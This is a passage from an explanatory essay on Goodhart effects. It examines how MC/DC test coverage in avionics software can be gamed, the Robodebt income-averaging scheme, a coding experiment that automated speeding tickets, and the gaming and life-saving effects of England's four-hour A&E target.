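| Vertical flight guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.2% | 85.6% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.0% | 74.9% |

For the split version of display manager 1, a typical set of 27 tests achieved full coverage but missed more than 98% of the faults. Many of those faults had effects inside the program that never reached an output. When Gay and colleagues also checked every internal variable, the tests found 72% of the faults. Testers would rarely do this in practice, because they would have to work out the right values for 576 variables instead of seven.

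The combined code needed more tests, and more tests usually find more faults. To separate the effect of better tests from the effect of more tests, the researchers cut the set built for the combined code to the size of the set built for the split code, then ran both on the split code. On display manager 1, the tests built for the split code found 1.5% of the faults, the reduced set found 25%, and the full set found 75%. Better tests therefore account for about a third of the improvement on that system, and the greater number of tests accounts for the rest. On the other three systems, better tests account for between 50% and 60%.

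Gay and colleagues write that developers can "cheat" MC/DC by restructuring a program, and have an economic incentive to because testing is expensive. They recommend measuring coverage on a version of the program with combined logical expressions, even if the aircraft runs a version that splits them.

They also describe their results as close to a worst case. A model checker does only what is needed to meet each coverage goal and leaves other inputs at their default values. An engineer testing the door warning would probably try opening the door while nothing else was happening, even if the coverage rule didn't require it.

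### Coverage as a target or a by-product

One reply is that the standard requires testers to write tests from the requirements, not from the code. The coverage tool then finds code that those tests missed. In the door example, suppose the engines are running in every test. The tool reports that B has never been false. An engineer who looks for the requirement behind B finds none and so discovers the fault. A test generator would just add a test where B is false, perhaps TFT, without looking for a requirement.

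This intended use has some support. Gay and colleagues cite a 2000 study of satellite software in which Dupuy and Leveson improved the tests by adding MC/DC to functional testing.

Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), tested what happens when coverage becomes the target. They used the same four avionics systems, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump, with 250 mutants of each. They used a model checker to generate one group of tests for MC/DC coverage and compared it with a group of random tests of the same total length. They made a third group by taking 1,000 random tests and keeping only those that added coverage.

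| System | Faults found by tests generated for MC/DC | Faults found by random tests of the same length | Faults found by random tests selected for MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| Display manager 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
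| Infusion pump, drug delivery | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% |

The four avionics systems provide good evidence of a Goodhart effect. The generated tests and the selected random tests both covered between 93% and 100% of what MC/DC requires, but the selected tests found 10 to 23 percentage points more of the faults. High coverage was a better sign of good tests when the tests had not been built to achieve it. The generated tests were often only one or two steps long, so many ended before a fault could affect an output.

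The other three systems had the opposite result. Much of their behaviour appears only after a particular sequence of inputs, which random tests rarely produce. The random tests achieved only 49% to 64% of the required coverage. The generated tests found far more faults than the random tests did, though still fewer than half. Aiming at coverage can therefore help when the alternative would leave much of the program untested.

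The infusion pump software also had ten real faults from its development. In the drug-delivery part, these faults made 1.8% of the generated tests fail, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. In the alarm part, about 94% of each kind failed. These figures show how easily the tests exposed a problem, not how many faults they found, since a single failure is enough to alert a tester. Most of the faults were omissions or cases the specification left unclear. For example, the pump could start an infusion with an empty drug reservoir. As with the forgotten engine condition, covering the existing code doesn't reliably produce a test for something missing.

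Gay and colleagues agree that coverage works best as a supplement to other tests, but they point out that this use "relies on the honesty of the tester". The coverage figure is the same whether someone wrote the tests from the requirements or a tool generated them from the code. Gay and colleagues expect at least some developers to use such tools to save money.

### Requiring an effect on the output

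A stricter rule could make restructuring pointless. In *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2013), Whalen, Gay and colleagues proposed that each condition should have to affect a value that the tests check, usually an output, and not only its own decision. In the door example, TFT would no longer count as a test of B, because the button hides B's effect on the warning. The split code would then also need TFF, so it would require the same four tests as the single decision.

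Whalen and colleagues tried the new rule on the four avionics systems and a microwave oven controller. On the split versions, tests that met the rule found 91% to 98% of the planted faults, while ordinary MC/DC tests found 3% to 77%. Combining the decisions changed the share of faults found by at most three percentage points under the new rule and by 14 to 79 points under MC/DC. Under the new rule, a developer would therefore gain almost nothing by splitting up the code to make coverage easier at the expense of finding faults.

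The new rule can require many more tests. The split version of display manager 1 needed 236 tests instead of 26, although lateral flight guidance needed slightly fewer than before. A bigger problem is that some of the rule's goals are impossible to meet, because no test can make a certain condition affect an output. In the split microwave controller, 147 of the 472 goals were impossible, compared with five under MC/DC. A model checker can prove that a goal is impossible, but developers who write tests by hand would have to justify each exception themselves.

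In the seven-system comparison, tests generated for the new rule found more planted faults than random tests of the same length on every system. They did worse on the real faults in the infusion pump's alarms, where 40.4% of the generated tests exposed a fault, compared with 94.4% of the random tests. One of those faults appeared only if an alarm condition was present at start-up, which was common in the random tests but rare in the generated ones.

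The same small group of researchers, most of them at the University of Minnesota at the time, designed the new rule and ran all these experiments, often on the same systems. A trial by another group, using tests that engineers wrote from requirements, would be stronger evidence of how much the rule helps in practice.

### Code that tests run but do not check

Coverage also doesn't show whether a test checks the result, since a test can run every line of a program without comparing any output with the right answer. In *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026), Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain measured how often tests in eleven open-source Java libraries run code without checking it. For each branch the tests had taken, their tool forced the program to take the other branch and reran the relevant tests.

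In 18.2% of 32,944 cases, the program took a different path but no test failed. About a third of the methods with full coverage had at least one such case. The tests covered all eight branch outcomes of one method, which describes a command-line option in words. Seven of those outcomes could be reversed without any test failing, because the tests checked only that the description existed and how it began.

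Another example from Rahman and colleagues shows that a test can be useful without adding coverage. A method determines whether two intervals touch without overlapping. Its original test used one pair that touched and one that overlapped. If a programmer had written "ends at or before the other begins" instead of "ends exactly where the other begins", both checks would still have passed. Adding a pair with a gap between them exposes the mistake but covers no new branch, so a team that wanted only to raise its coverage would have no reason to add it.

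The 18.2% figure overstates the problem. The researchers examined 22 of these cases and found that eight made no difference to any result that mattered and one came from the way the tool records execution. Eleven needed a different input, and in the other two the tests did not check a visible difference. The libraries were not aircraft software, and the tool measured branch coverage of compiled code instead of MC/DC. There is also no evidence that the developers wrote the tests to raise coverage, so these gaps may be oversights. In aviation, the assessment process that Hayhurst and colleagues set out includes separate reviews of the test cases and their results, which should catch a test that checks nothing.

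### Whether companies restructure their code

The experiments show that a company could make MC/DC easier to satisfy by splitting decisions, but none of these studies documents a company doing so. The best evidence that the risk worried regulators comes from the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of software specialists from American, European and Canadian authorities.

CAST's *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2002) dealt with a more serious loophole. Some developers and toolmakers counted an expression as a decision only if it controlled a branch, such as an "if" statement. A programmer could then exempt every "and" and "or" from MC/DC by moving them into ordinary assignments. CAST rejected this interpretation. It also said that if a manufacturer proposed a weaker branch-based measure for less critical software, reviewers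 should check that programmers were not moving logic to reduce testing.

This is evidence that a weaker interpretation was in use, but not that anyone had rewritten code to exploit it. CAST suggested innocent causes, including poor training materials, tools from outside aviation and disagreement among the people who wrote the standard.

CAST also claimed that, under its interpretation, MC/DC would deal with the logic "no matter how" programmers distributed it. Every "and" and "or" would indeed get some testing, but for the split door warning, three tests satisfy that interpretation and still miss the fault. Hayhurst and colleagues had warned a year earlier that covering the parts of a decision does not always cover the whole.

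Programmers often split long expressions to make them easier to read or to avoid calculating something twice, so split code alone is not evidence of cheating. Engineers also design much control software as diagrams in tools such as Simulink, where each "and" or "or" is a separate block. In 2016, Gay and colleagues reported that such tools measured MC/DC one block at a time, so a team that measured coverage on the diagram would get the easier version of the rule without intending to. To find out whether companies split decisions to reduce testing, researchers would need successive versions of certified code and records of when the programmers learned how many tests the original required.

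## Benefit rules and speed limits turned into code

Unlike MC/DC, which engineers devised for a tool to measure, most laws were written for officials and judges to apply. To automate a law, someone has to restate it as a calculation on the available data. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials replaced the calculation in the law with one that needed less data, and the government used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. In an American experiment, programmers had all the data they needed to enforce a speed limit, but their programs still produced different numbers of tickets for the same driver.

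### Income by the fortnight and by the year

Australia pays unemployment benefits and other income support fortnightly, and under the Social Security Act 1991 the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The purpose is to support people while they need it, so wages from earlier in the year should not count against someone who has since lost their job.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments using income averaging. It divided the annual pay that a person's employer had reported to the tax office evenly among the fortnights, and treated the result as the person's income in each one. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department demanded the difference back.

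Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lawfully draws benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year, with no other income. They earned A$26,000 that year, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work. The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a hypothetical rule, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of income does not affect it, and each dollar after that reduces it by 50 cents.

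| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | Not claimed |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 |

The calculation shows an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight out of work, or A$5,850 in all, although the person owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435.

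The same formula can miss a real overpayment. Suppose someone else draws benefits all year, earns A$200 every second fortnight and conceals it. Their average income is A$100 a fortnight, which does not affect the benefit, so the formula produces no debt. Under the invented rule, this person was overpaid A$50 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$650 in total.

Averaging gives the right answer if pay is steady over the period. In the first example, it would also have worked if the employer had reported that the job lasted only 13 fortnights, because the system could spread pay over the dates an employer gave. But the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), explained in its overview that employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year (reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Students were especially exposed to averaging errors.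 Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide, so a student's working and studying months rarely fit neatly into one tax year.

### An old formula without the investigation

Australian agencies had already used averaging for more than 30 years when Robodebt began, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme. Compliance officers first checked the file, contacted the recipient and asked employers for pay details. If this full investigation did not show how much the person earned in each fortnight, they turned to averaging. Averaging sometimes overestimated a person's income, but apparently not often, and few people complained.

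The investigations took a lot of staff time. In 2014 officials counted 866,857 cases from three financial years in which tax-office data suggested that someone had under-reported their pay. The department had enough staff to review about 30,000 cases a year, so the backlog alone would have taken nearly 29 years to clear. Under the new proposal, a computer would calculate the debts and recipients would deal with them online.

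Officials made several choices that the formula did not require. They treated the annual figure as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it, although compliance officers had previously had to find the evidence. Recipients might have to document their pay from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. According to the Royal Commission, officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

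Many people did not respond. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some had logged in and confirmed a correct figure for their annual pay, without any warning that the department would then average it.

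The penalty was a separate choice, and the department could lawfully charge it only with evidence that a person had failed to report a change in income. An annual total cannot provide that evidence, even when the debt is real.

In the old system, an officer who contacted the employer in the first example would have learned that the job lasted half the year. The formula would have made the same mistake in either system, but the officer's investigation would usually have prevented the mistake from becoming a debt.

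### Legal advice and the savings target

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. Staff tested averaging before the proposal went to Cabinet. In one test on cases from 2010–11, 94% came out as overpayments. These cases already looked suspicious, so the high share is not proof of error.

A summary covering all three years should have worried officials more. It recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. If the usual calculation was right, people did not owe about 12% of the total calculated by averaging. The overcharges would have been larger than that net figure, because averaging also makes some debts too small.

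The Department of Social Services, a different department, was responsible for benefit policy. On 7 November 2014, its policy staff advised that averaging did not accord with the legislation and could produce wrong debts, and that the department could not let such debts reach a tribunal. In December, its lawyers advised more cautiously that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Meanwhile, staff at the Department of Human Services had read one section of the Social Security Act as permitting averaging. According to the checklist in their draft proposal, no legislation was necessary, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that they had consulted their own department's lawyers about the draft.

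In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a minute that cited the policy department's advice that the scheme would need legislative change. By 3 March the version for Cabinet said that no legislative change was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. It still proposed 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings from them had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission concluded from this that nobody closely involved could have believed that officials had dropped averaging or otherwise removed the need for new legislation.

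The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, by intentionally misleading officers of the policy department in 2015, and Serena Wilson, of the policy department, by intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It found that the other four people, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. Both findings about Morrison can be right, because a minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without being corrupt.

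The scheme continued for almost three years after its errors became public. During that time, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts, but the government did not end the practice until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that parts of it were unlawful.

### Debts, refunds and compensation

The Australian government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

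The debts were unlawful because averaging alone could not establish them, but some of the people did owe money. The first figure, A$1.763 billion, is therefore not the amount by which the government overstated what people owed. The settlement has a category for people whose debts, recalculated from other evidence, were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered.

The government has since refunded or cancelled the debts. It paid about A$112 million under a first settlement, which the court approved in 2021. After the Royal Commission uncovered documents about what officials had known, the parties agreed on a further A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to the broadcaster SBS. They can accept a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their circumstances, or ask for an individual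 assessment. The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individually assessed payments are not due to start until mid-2028.

The scheme also lost money. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million to implement, run and wind back, or A$565 million after savings. The savings were therefore about A$406 million, less than a quarter of the A$1.7 billion forecast for the whole package. The estimate predates the additional A$475 million in compensation.

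### A cheaper test or a Goodhart effect

Robodebt produced false debts because officials had replaced the legal test with a cheaper one that measured something else, not because recipients tried to game the check. An honest person with uneven pay could get a false debt at any point in the scheme.

One statistical regularity did break down, however. An average was usually a fair estimate when officers had investigated and found nothing better, often with the recipient's agreement. It was much less accurate for people who had never received the letter. A mismatch with tax data also became weaker evidence as officials moved beyond the riskiest files. The Royal Commission thought that the 20,000 or so files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money owed. This resembles the extremal variant that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, where a relationship fails outside the range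 in which people had relied on it. But officials had expanded the scheme to clear a backlog, and the failure didn't require anyone to search for a loophole.

A Goodhart effect is more plausible in the savings target. The reviews were meant to ensure that people received what the law allowed, but ministers and the budget process counted the money the government expected to recover. A formula that overstates debts does better on that measure than an accurate one, at least until people challenge the debts. In a passage Beach quotes, the Royal Commission described "a pervasive sense of pressure" moving down through the departments.

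There is less evidence that this pressure led officials to choose averaging. The 2014 emails in *Operation Myrtleford* are mostly about the number of unreviewed cases and the work needed to review them. One official noted that the savings might approach A$1 billion, but this doesn't show that officials preferred averaging because it inflated debts. Stronger evidence would be officials choosing the less accurate of two equally cheap methods because they expected it to bring in more money.

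The savings target explains the scheme's survival better than its origin. If the government had dropped averaging, it would have lost most of the expected savings or had to ask Parliament to change the basis of past payments. Goodhart's second reason for the failure of targets also applies, since ministers who wanted to show success kept defending the scheme after the press had reported false debts. Robodebt seems to have begun as plain substitution, and the pressure to deliver savings then gave officials a reason to ignore the errors.

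### Fifty-two programs for one drive

Robodebt lacked the fortnightly figures that the law required. A speed limit looks easier to automate, because a program only has to compare two numbers. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by having 52 programmers each write a program to issue speeding tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks to do the work.

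All three groups worked from a Toyota Prius's speed during an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route, but the researchers gave them different instructions. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The students disagreed about what counts as one offence. A police officer who stops a speeding driver writes one ticket, but a sensor may record the same driver's speed hundreds of times. The law did not define where one offence ended and the next began, because lawmakers had not expected anyone to enforce it this way.

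A hypothetical drive shows how large the effect can be. The speed limit is 50 miles per hour, and a sensor records the car's speed once a second. The car travels at 53 for 60 seconds, drops to 49 for two seconds, then travels at 54 for 30 seconds.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 90 |
| One for each unbroken period above the limit | 2 |
| The same, but ignoring dips shorter than five seconds | 1 |
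| Only for speeds more than 5 miles per hour above the limit | 0 |

If the sensor took ten readings a second, the first program would issue 900 tickets for the same driving, and the other three programs' totals would not change.

The tolerance in the last row resembles ordinary policing. Ars Technica reports that most officers allow 5 to 10 miles per hour above the limit. It also reports that some students who coded the letter of the law found their programs issued far more tickets than a real officer would. Some leniency also makes practical sense because, during the commute, hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it.

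Shay and colleagues found that the reviewed specification reduced but did not eliminate the differences between programs. This suggests that unclear instructions caused some of the differences, and that even careful instructions leave programmers some choices. The students had no legal training, so the experiment does not show how much experienced lawyers would have disagreed. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the students were asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

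The spread was not a Goodhart effect, because nothing suggests that anyone rewarded the students for issuing more or fewer tickets. But if a city paid a contractor for each ticket, the contractor could profit from the same choices. On the invented road, changing how the program counted offences could raise the number of tickets from one to 90, and every ticket would still correspond to a real reading above the limit.

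### Leniency that the law leaves out

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that some inefficiency in law enforcement is worth keeping. They write that legislators made many laws on the unstated assumption that officials would show leniency and discretion. If a machine catches every violation, the same law becomes much harsher in effect. They propose that an agency that automates one part of enforcement should keep or add human judgment in another.

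Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. In Robodebt, the department automated the search for mismatches, the calculation of debts and much of the work of demanding repayment. Staff numbers therefore no longer limited how many mistakes it could make. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Under Hartzog and colleagues' proposal, the department could have automated the search but still had an officer investigate before it demanded any money.

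Human discretion can be unfair, which weakens this argument. An officer may let one driver go and fine another for the same speed. A programmer can instead write leniency into the rule and apply it to everybody. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. This works for small errors that designers can predict, but less well for unusual circumstances, such as a driver speeding to get an injured passenger to hospital, unless drivers can easily appeal to a person.

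### The case for coded rules

A program gives the same answer for the same facts, whichever office handles the case. Coding a law can also expose gaps in it, much as restating Erdős's problems in Lean exposed missing conditions. The 52 programs showed that the speeding law needed to define a single offence. A legislature could add that definition before any city bought an automated system, and drivers would then know the rule too.

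Robodebt might have benefited from the same discipline. A program that followed the Social Security Act closely would need a separate income figure for each of the 26 fortnights. The tax office supplied only one total, and a total of A$26,000 can be divided among 26 fortnights in countless ways. Somebody would have had to write a line of code that filled in the missing figures and state which part of the Act allowed it. Staff who believed that averaging was lawful would have cited the section they had found. A lawyer could then have compared one line of code with one section of the Act, though the citation alone would not have settled whether averaging was lawful.

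Researchers have designed programming languages to make this comparison easier. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes M++, which formalizes French tax law. Its programs follow the structure of the tax rules, and the language is suited to proving that a calculation is correct. A related French language, Catala, is designed for laws that state a general rule and then list exceptions, so that lawyers can read the code beside the statute. When Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced Catala in 2021, they used it to code France's family benefits and found a bug that made the official implementation depart from the law.

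Lawyers still have to check the coded rules against the statute. If somebody had specified Robodebt's calculation as "divide annual pay by 26", a verifier would have accepted a program that did that.

Outsiders can help if they can see the rules. At the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their experiment, the legal scholar Harry Surden pointed out that tax-preparation software already contains many legal judgments, which the US tax authority accepts largely without question, according to Robohub. The researchers recommended common standards for automated enforcement and open access to the code. Ten years later, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and give people a clear way to seek review.

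Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt. If the department had published the formula, anyone with uneven pay could have found the error with a calculator. Publication would have done less for people who never received a notice. The most useful safeguard for them would have been the old requirement to investigate before demanding money. Officials in both departments already knew about the problem in early 2015.

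## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

England's four-hour target for emergency departments measures something patients want, a short stay, whereas Robodebt's formula did not measure what the law required. Hospitals still gamed the target, but there is good evidence that it saved lives.

The four-hour target was meant to make emergency care timely. How soon patients need treatment varies, since a stroke needs it at once and a sprained wrist can wait, but the target sets one limit for everybody. Under the standard in NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2026* (2026), 95% of patients should leave an accident and emergency (A&E) department within four hours of arriving, whether they go home, to a ward or to another hospital. A program can check this from each patient's arrival and departure times.

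The target doesn't measure whether the diagnosis was right or the patient recovered. The four hours include treatment, so a visit is less likely to meet the target if the doctor spends longer with the patient. Stays of five hours and fifteen hours each count as one failure.

### The standard and the results

The government announced the target in 2000. The required share of patients was 90% from March 2003 and 98% from January 2005, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). It fell to 95% in November 2010 and has stayed there, but the National Health Service (NHS) has also had lower interim targets since 2023. These include 78% by March 2026 (The King's Fund, *What's going on with A&E waiting times?*) and, most recently, 85% by 2028–29 (National Audit Office, *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*, 2026).

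| Period | Standard | Share of patients who left within four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An increase each year | 77% |
| April to June 2004 | 90% | 94.7% |
| 2013–14 | 95% | 95.7% |
| 2022–23 | 95% | 70.8% |
| 2025–26 | 95%, with an interim target of 78% by March 2026 | 74.9% |

Hospitals last met the national standard in 2013–14. In 2025–26, emergency departments dealt with 74.9% of patients within four hours, but the rate varied widely by type of department. Major departments, which treat the most serious cases, managed 60.9%, while the smaller specialist and minor-injury units managed at least 96%, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*.

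On these figures, about 40% of visits were to the smaller units. If that share rose to nearly 70%, the national figure would reach 85% without any major department getting faster. The NHS has allocated £250 million to put more urgent treatment centres and same-day emergency care alongside existing departments. This may well help patients, but part of any rise in the national figure could come from the change in where patients are seen.

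Raw counts can mislead too. In September 2026, NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) reported a record number of patients dealt with within four hours. Yearly visits have grown by 6.5 million since 2011–12, to about 28 million, so the number dealt with in time can reach a record while the percentage stays far below the standard.

Managers had strong reasons to care about the percentage. From 2001 the government publicly rated each NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) from zero to three stars, and chief executives of trusts that failed key targets risked losing their jobs. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed 95% in any week was also fined about US$300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating one. Many departments installed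 screens that changed colour as a patient approached the limit, and hired staff to monitor waiting times.

### Ways to beat the clock

Bevan and Hood collected the early evidence of gaming in a second paper, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Gwyn Bevan had helped to develop the star ratings at the Commission for Health Improvement, the official inspectorate. The table combines the practices in that paper with two that Gruber and colleagues examined later.

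| Practice | Evidence | Measured or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Patients leave just before four hours | Recorded times | Measured |
| Staff enter a false time | Last digits of recorded times | Measured, under 1% of records |
| Doctors admit patients who would otherwise have gone home | Recorded admissions | Estimated from records |
| Managers bring in extra staff during the measurement period | Surveys by the British Medical Association | Reported by doctors |
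| Managers cancel operations during the measurement period | The same surveys | Reported by doctors |
| Patients wait in ambulances outside | The inspectorate's 2003 report | Reported by inspectors |
| Trolleys in hallways count as beds | The inspectorate's 2002 report | Reported by inspectors |

Relabelling trolleys as beds helped hospitals meet a separate target, which gave them 12 hours to find a bed for a patient they were admitting. Bringing in extra staff is an odd kind of gaming, since the patients who came in that week probably got better care. But the published figure is then misleading because it describes an unusually good week, and if managers also cancelled operations, other patients were worse off.

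Holding patients in ambulances outside the department is worse, because a waiting ambulance can't answer the next call. The clock starts when a patient enters the department, so time in the ambulance doesn't count. Bevan and Hood cite one fatal case. Neither they nor the inspectors say how often hospitals did this.

False times are the easiest practice to test for. If nobody alters the records, every final digit should appear about equally often in stays measured in minutes. If staff often changed 247 minutes to 240 or 239, digits such as 0 and 9 would be too common. Gruber and colleagues found that less than 1% of records looked altered. The test would miss made-up times with varied final digits, but they also note that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If falsifying records had been easy and common, many of those hospitals would presumably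 have falsified a few more and avoided the fine.

Official audits were patchy. In 2004 the National Audit Office found weaknesses in how departments recorded time, and some of their computer systems were more than ten years old. In 2004–05 the official figure was 96% within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had got through in that time. Patients may misremember or start counting at a different moment. Still, the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so data that the hospitals didn't supply also showed some improvement.

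The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 55 trusts and concluded that reporting errors did not undermine the national trends. Checks for accuracy would not have detected ambulance queues, though, because the queues improved the recorded waiting times without making them inaccurate. Bevan and Hood complained that nobody audited the data systematically. They suspected that ministers preferred not to look, which is close to the second of Goodhart's reasons why targets fail.

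### Estimating the effect from the spike

The target's effect on patients is hard to measure. It applied to every hospital in England, so there were no hospitals without it to compare, and no systematic data on waits exist from before 2004. Gruber and colleagues used the gaming as evidence, drawing on data from 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

The number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval has a very large spike just before 240 minutes and drops sharply after it. There is no medical reason for a spike at four hours, and data from a large American hospital don't show one. Economists call this pattern bunching. They developed the method for measuring it to study taxpayers who keep their income just below a level where the tax changes.

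The researchers first estimated when patients would have left without the deadline. They set aside everyone who left between 180 and 400 minutes, where the target could have made a difference, then fitted a smooth curve to the other intervals and extended it across the gap. They chose the start of the gap by eye. They chose its end so that the surplus of patients leaving before four hours equalled the shortage afterwards, since the extra early leavers must have come from those who would have left late.

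The estimated effect on waits is the difference between the curve and the real data. Patients in the gap left 21 minutes sooner on average, a reduction of 8%. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner. Across all patients, including the many the target didn't affect, the average reduction was 7 minutes.

Measuring the target's effect on admissions and deaths requires further analysis. The share of patients admitted also spikes at four hours, but this alone doesn't prove that the target changed any doctor's decision. Patients with long stays tend to be sicker, and the deadline moves some of them into the hour before the limit, which could raise the share admitted in that hour even if doctors' decisions stayed the same.

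In an invented example, doctors without a deadline would admit 30% of patients who leave in the fourth hour and 50% of those who leave later. With the deadline, some of the later patients leave in the fourth hour instead, and they make up a quarter of everyone who leaves in that hour. If the deadline doesn't change any admission decisions, the admission rate for that hour should be three quarters of 30% plus one quarter of 50%, which is 35%. If hospitals actually admit 40%, the deadline caused the extra five percentage points. The same calculation works for tests, costs and deaths.

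### More admissions and fewer deaths

The real increase in admissions was 4.6 percentage points, about 12% more than the calculation predicts without a change in decisions. Most of these patients would otherwise have gone home. The additional admissions did not significantly increase hospital procedures or days spent in hospital, so Gruber and colleagues think many were "placeholders" that stopped the four-hour clock. Inpatient payments still rose by about US$126 per patient, or 5%, because the government pays hospitals by the type of admission.

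Doctors also ordered about one more test for every ten patients, apparently to reach a decision sooner. The number of treatments in the emergency department did not change.

Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points (four per 1,000), a 14% reduction. The journal version of the study, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same reduction and the same 21 minutes. In the 2019 version, the reduction in deaths after a year is 3.1%. This percentage is smaller mainly because more patients have died from any cause by then, while the number of lives saved falls only slightly. In 2012–13, an estimated 17,800 people survived at least 30 days because of the target.

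If each person gained only one year of life, which is a cautious assumption, the cost was about US$43,000 per year. This is just above the range that British health officials normally accept, then US$28,000 to US$42,000, and well below common American benchmarks.

Two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved these patients. Among 36 types of diagnosis, the most serious ones had the largest reductions in waiting and in deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. On days when the wards were full, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet waits and deaths fell by about as much as on other days.

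The causes of death are also consistent with faster treatment saving lives. About 70% of the reduction in deaths was in circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which need quick treatment. Among specific causes, the largest effects were for strokes and similar conditions. Deaths from cancer, where an hour more or less in the emergency department should make little difference, did not change significantly.

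### The assumptions behind the estimate

The fall in deaths could have occurred without any lives being saved. If doctors hurried healthier patients through as the deadline approached, the fourth hour would look safer even though nobody's care had improved, because few of those patients were likely to die whenever they left. The method assumes that the patients whom doctors moved forward were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours.

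Gruber and colleagues tested this assumption by applying their calculation to facts that doctors cannot change, such as age. If doctors had favoured younger patients, the target would have appeared to lower patients' ages. They found no such effect for age or arrival by ambulance, but a small one for sex. The patients moved forward also had slightly worse medical histories than the rest, by about 4% on a standard score, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was. The assumption is also plausible because a typical department had only three or four patients near the limit at once, and about as many doctors on shift, so doctors rarely had much choice about whom to move forward.

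The method also assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. That would be wrong if hospitals had neglected quick cases to get slow ones out within four hours. The researchers found that staff did divert effort to patients nearing the limit, but only from other slow cases. When many patients were close to four hours, new arrivals who were likely to need more than three hours waited longer, but those with simpler problems did not.

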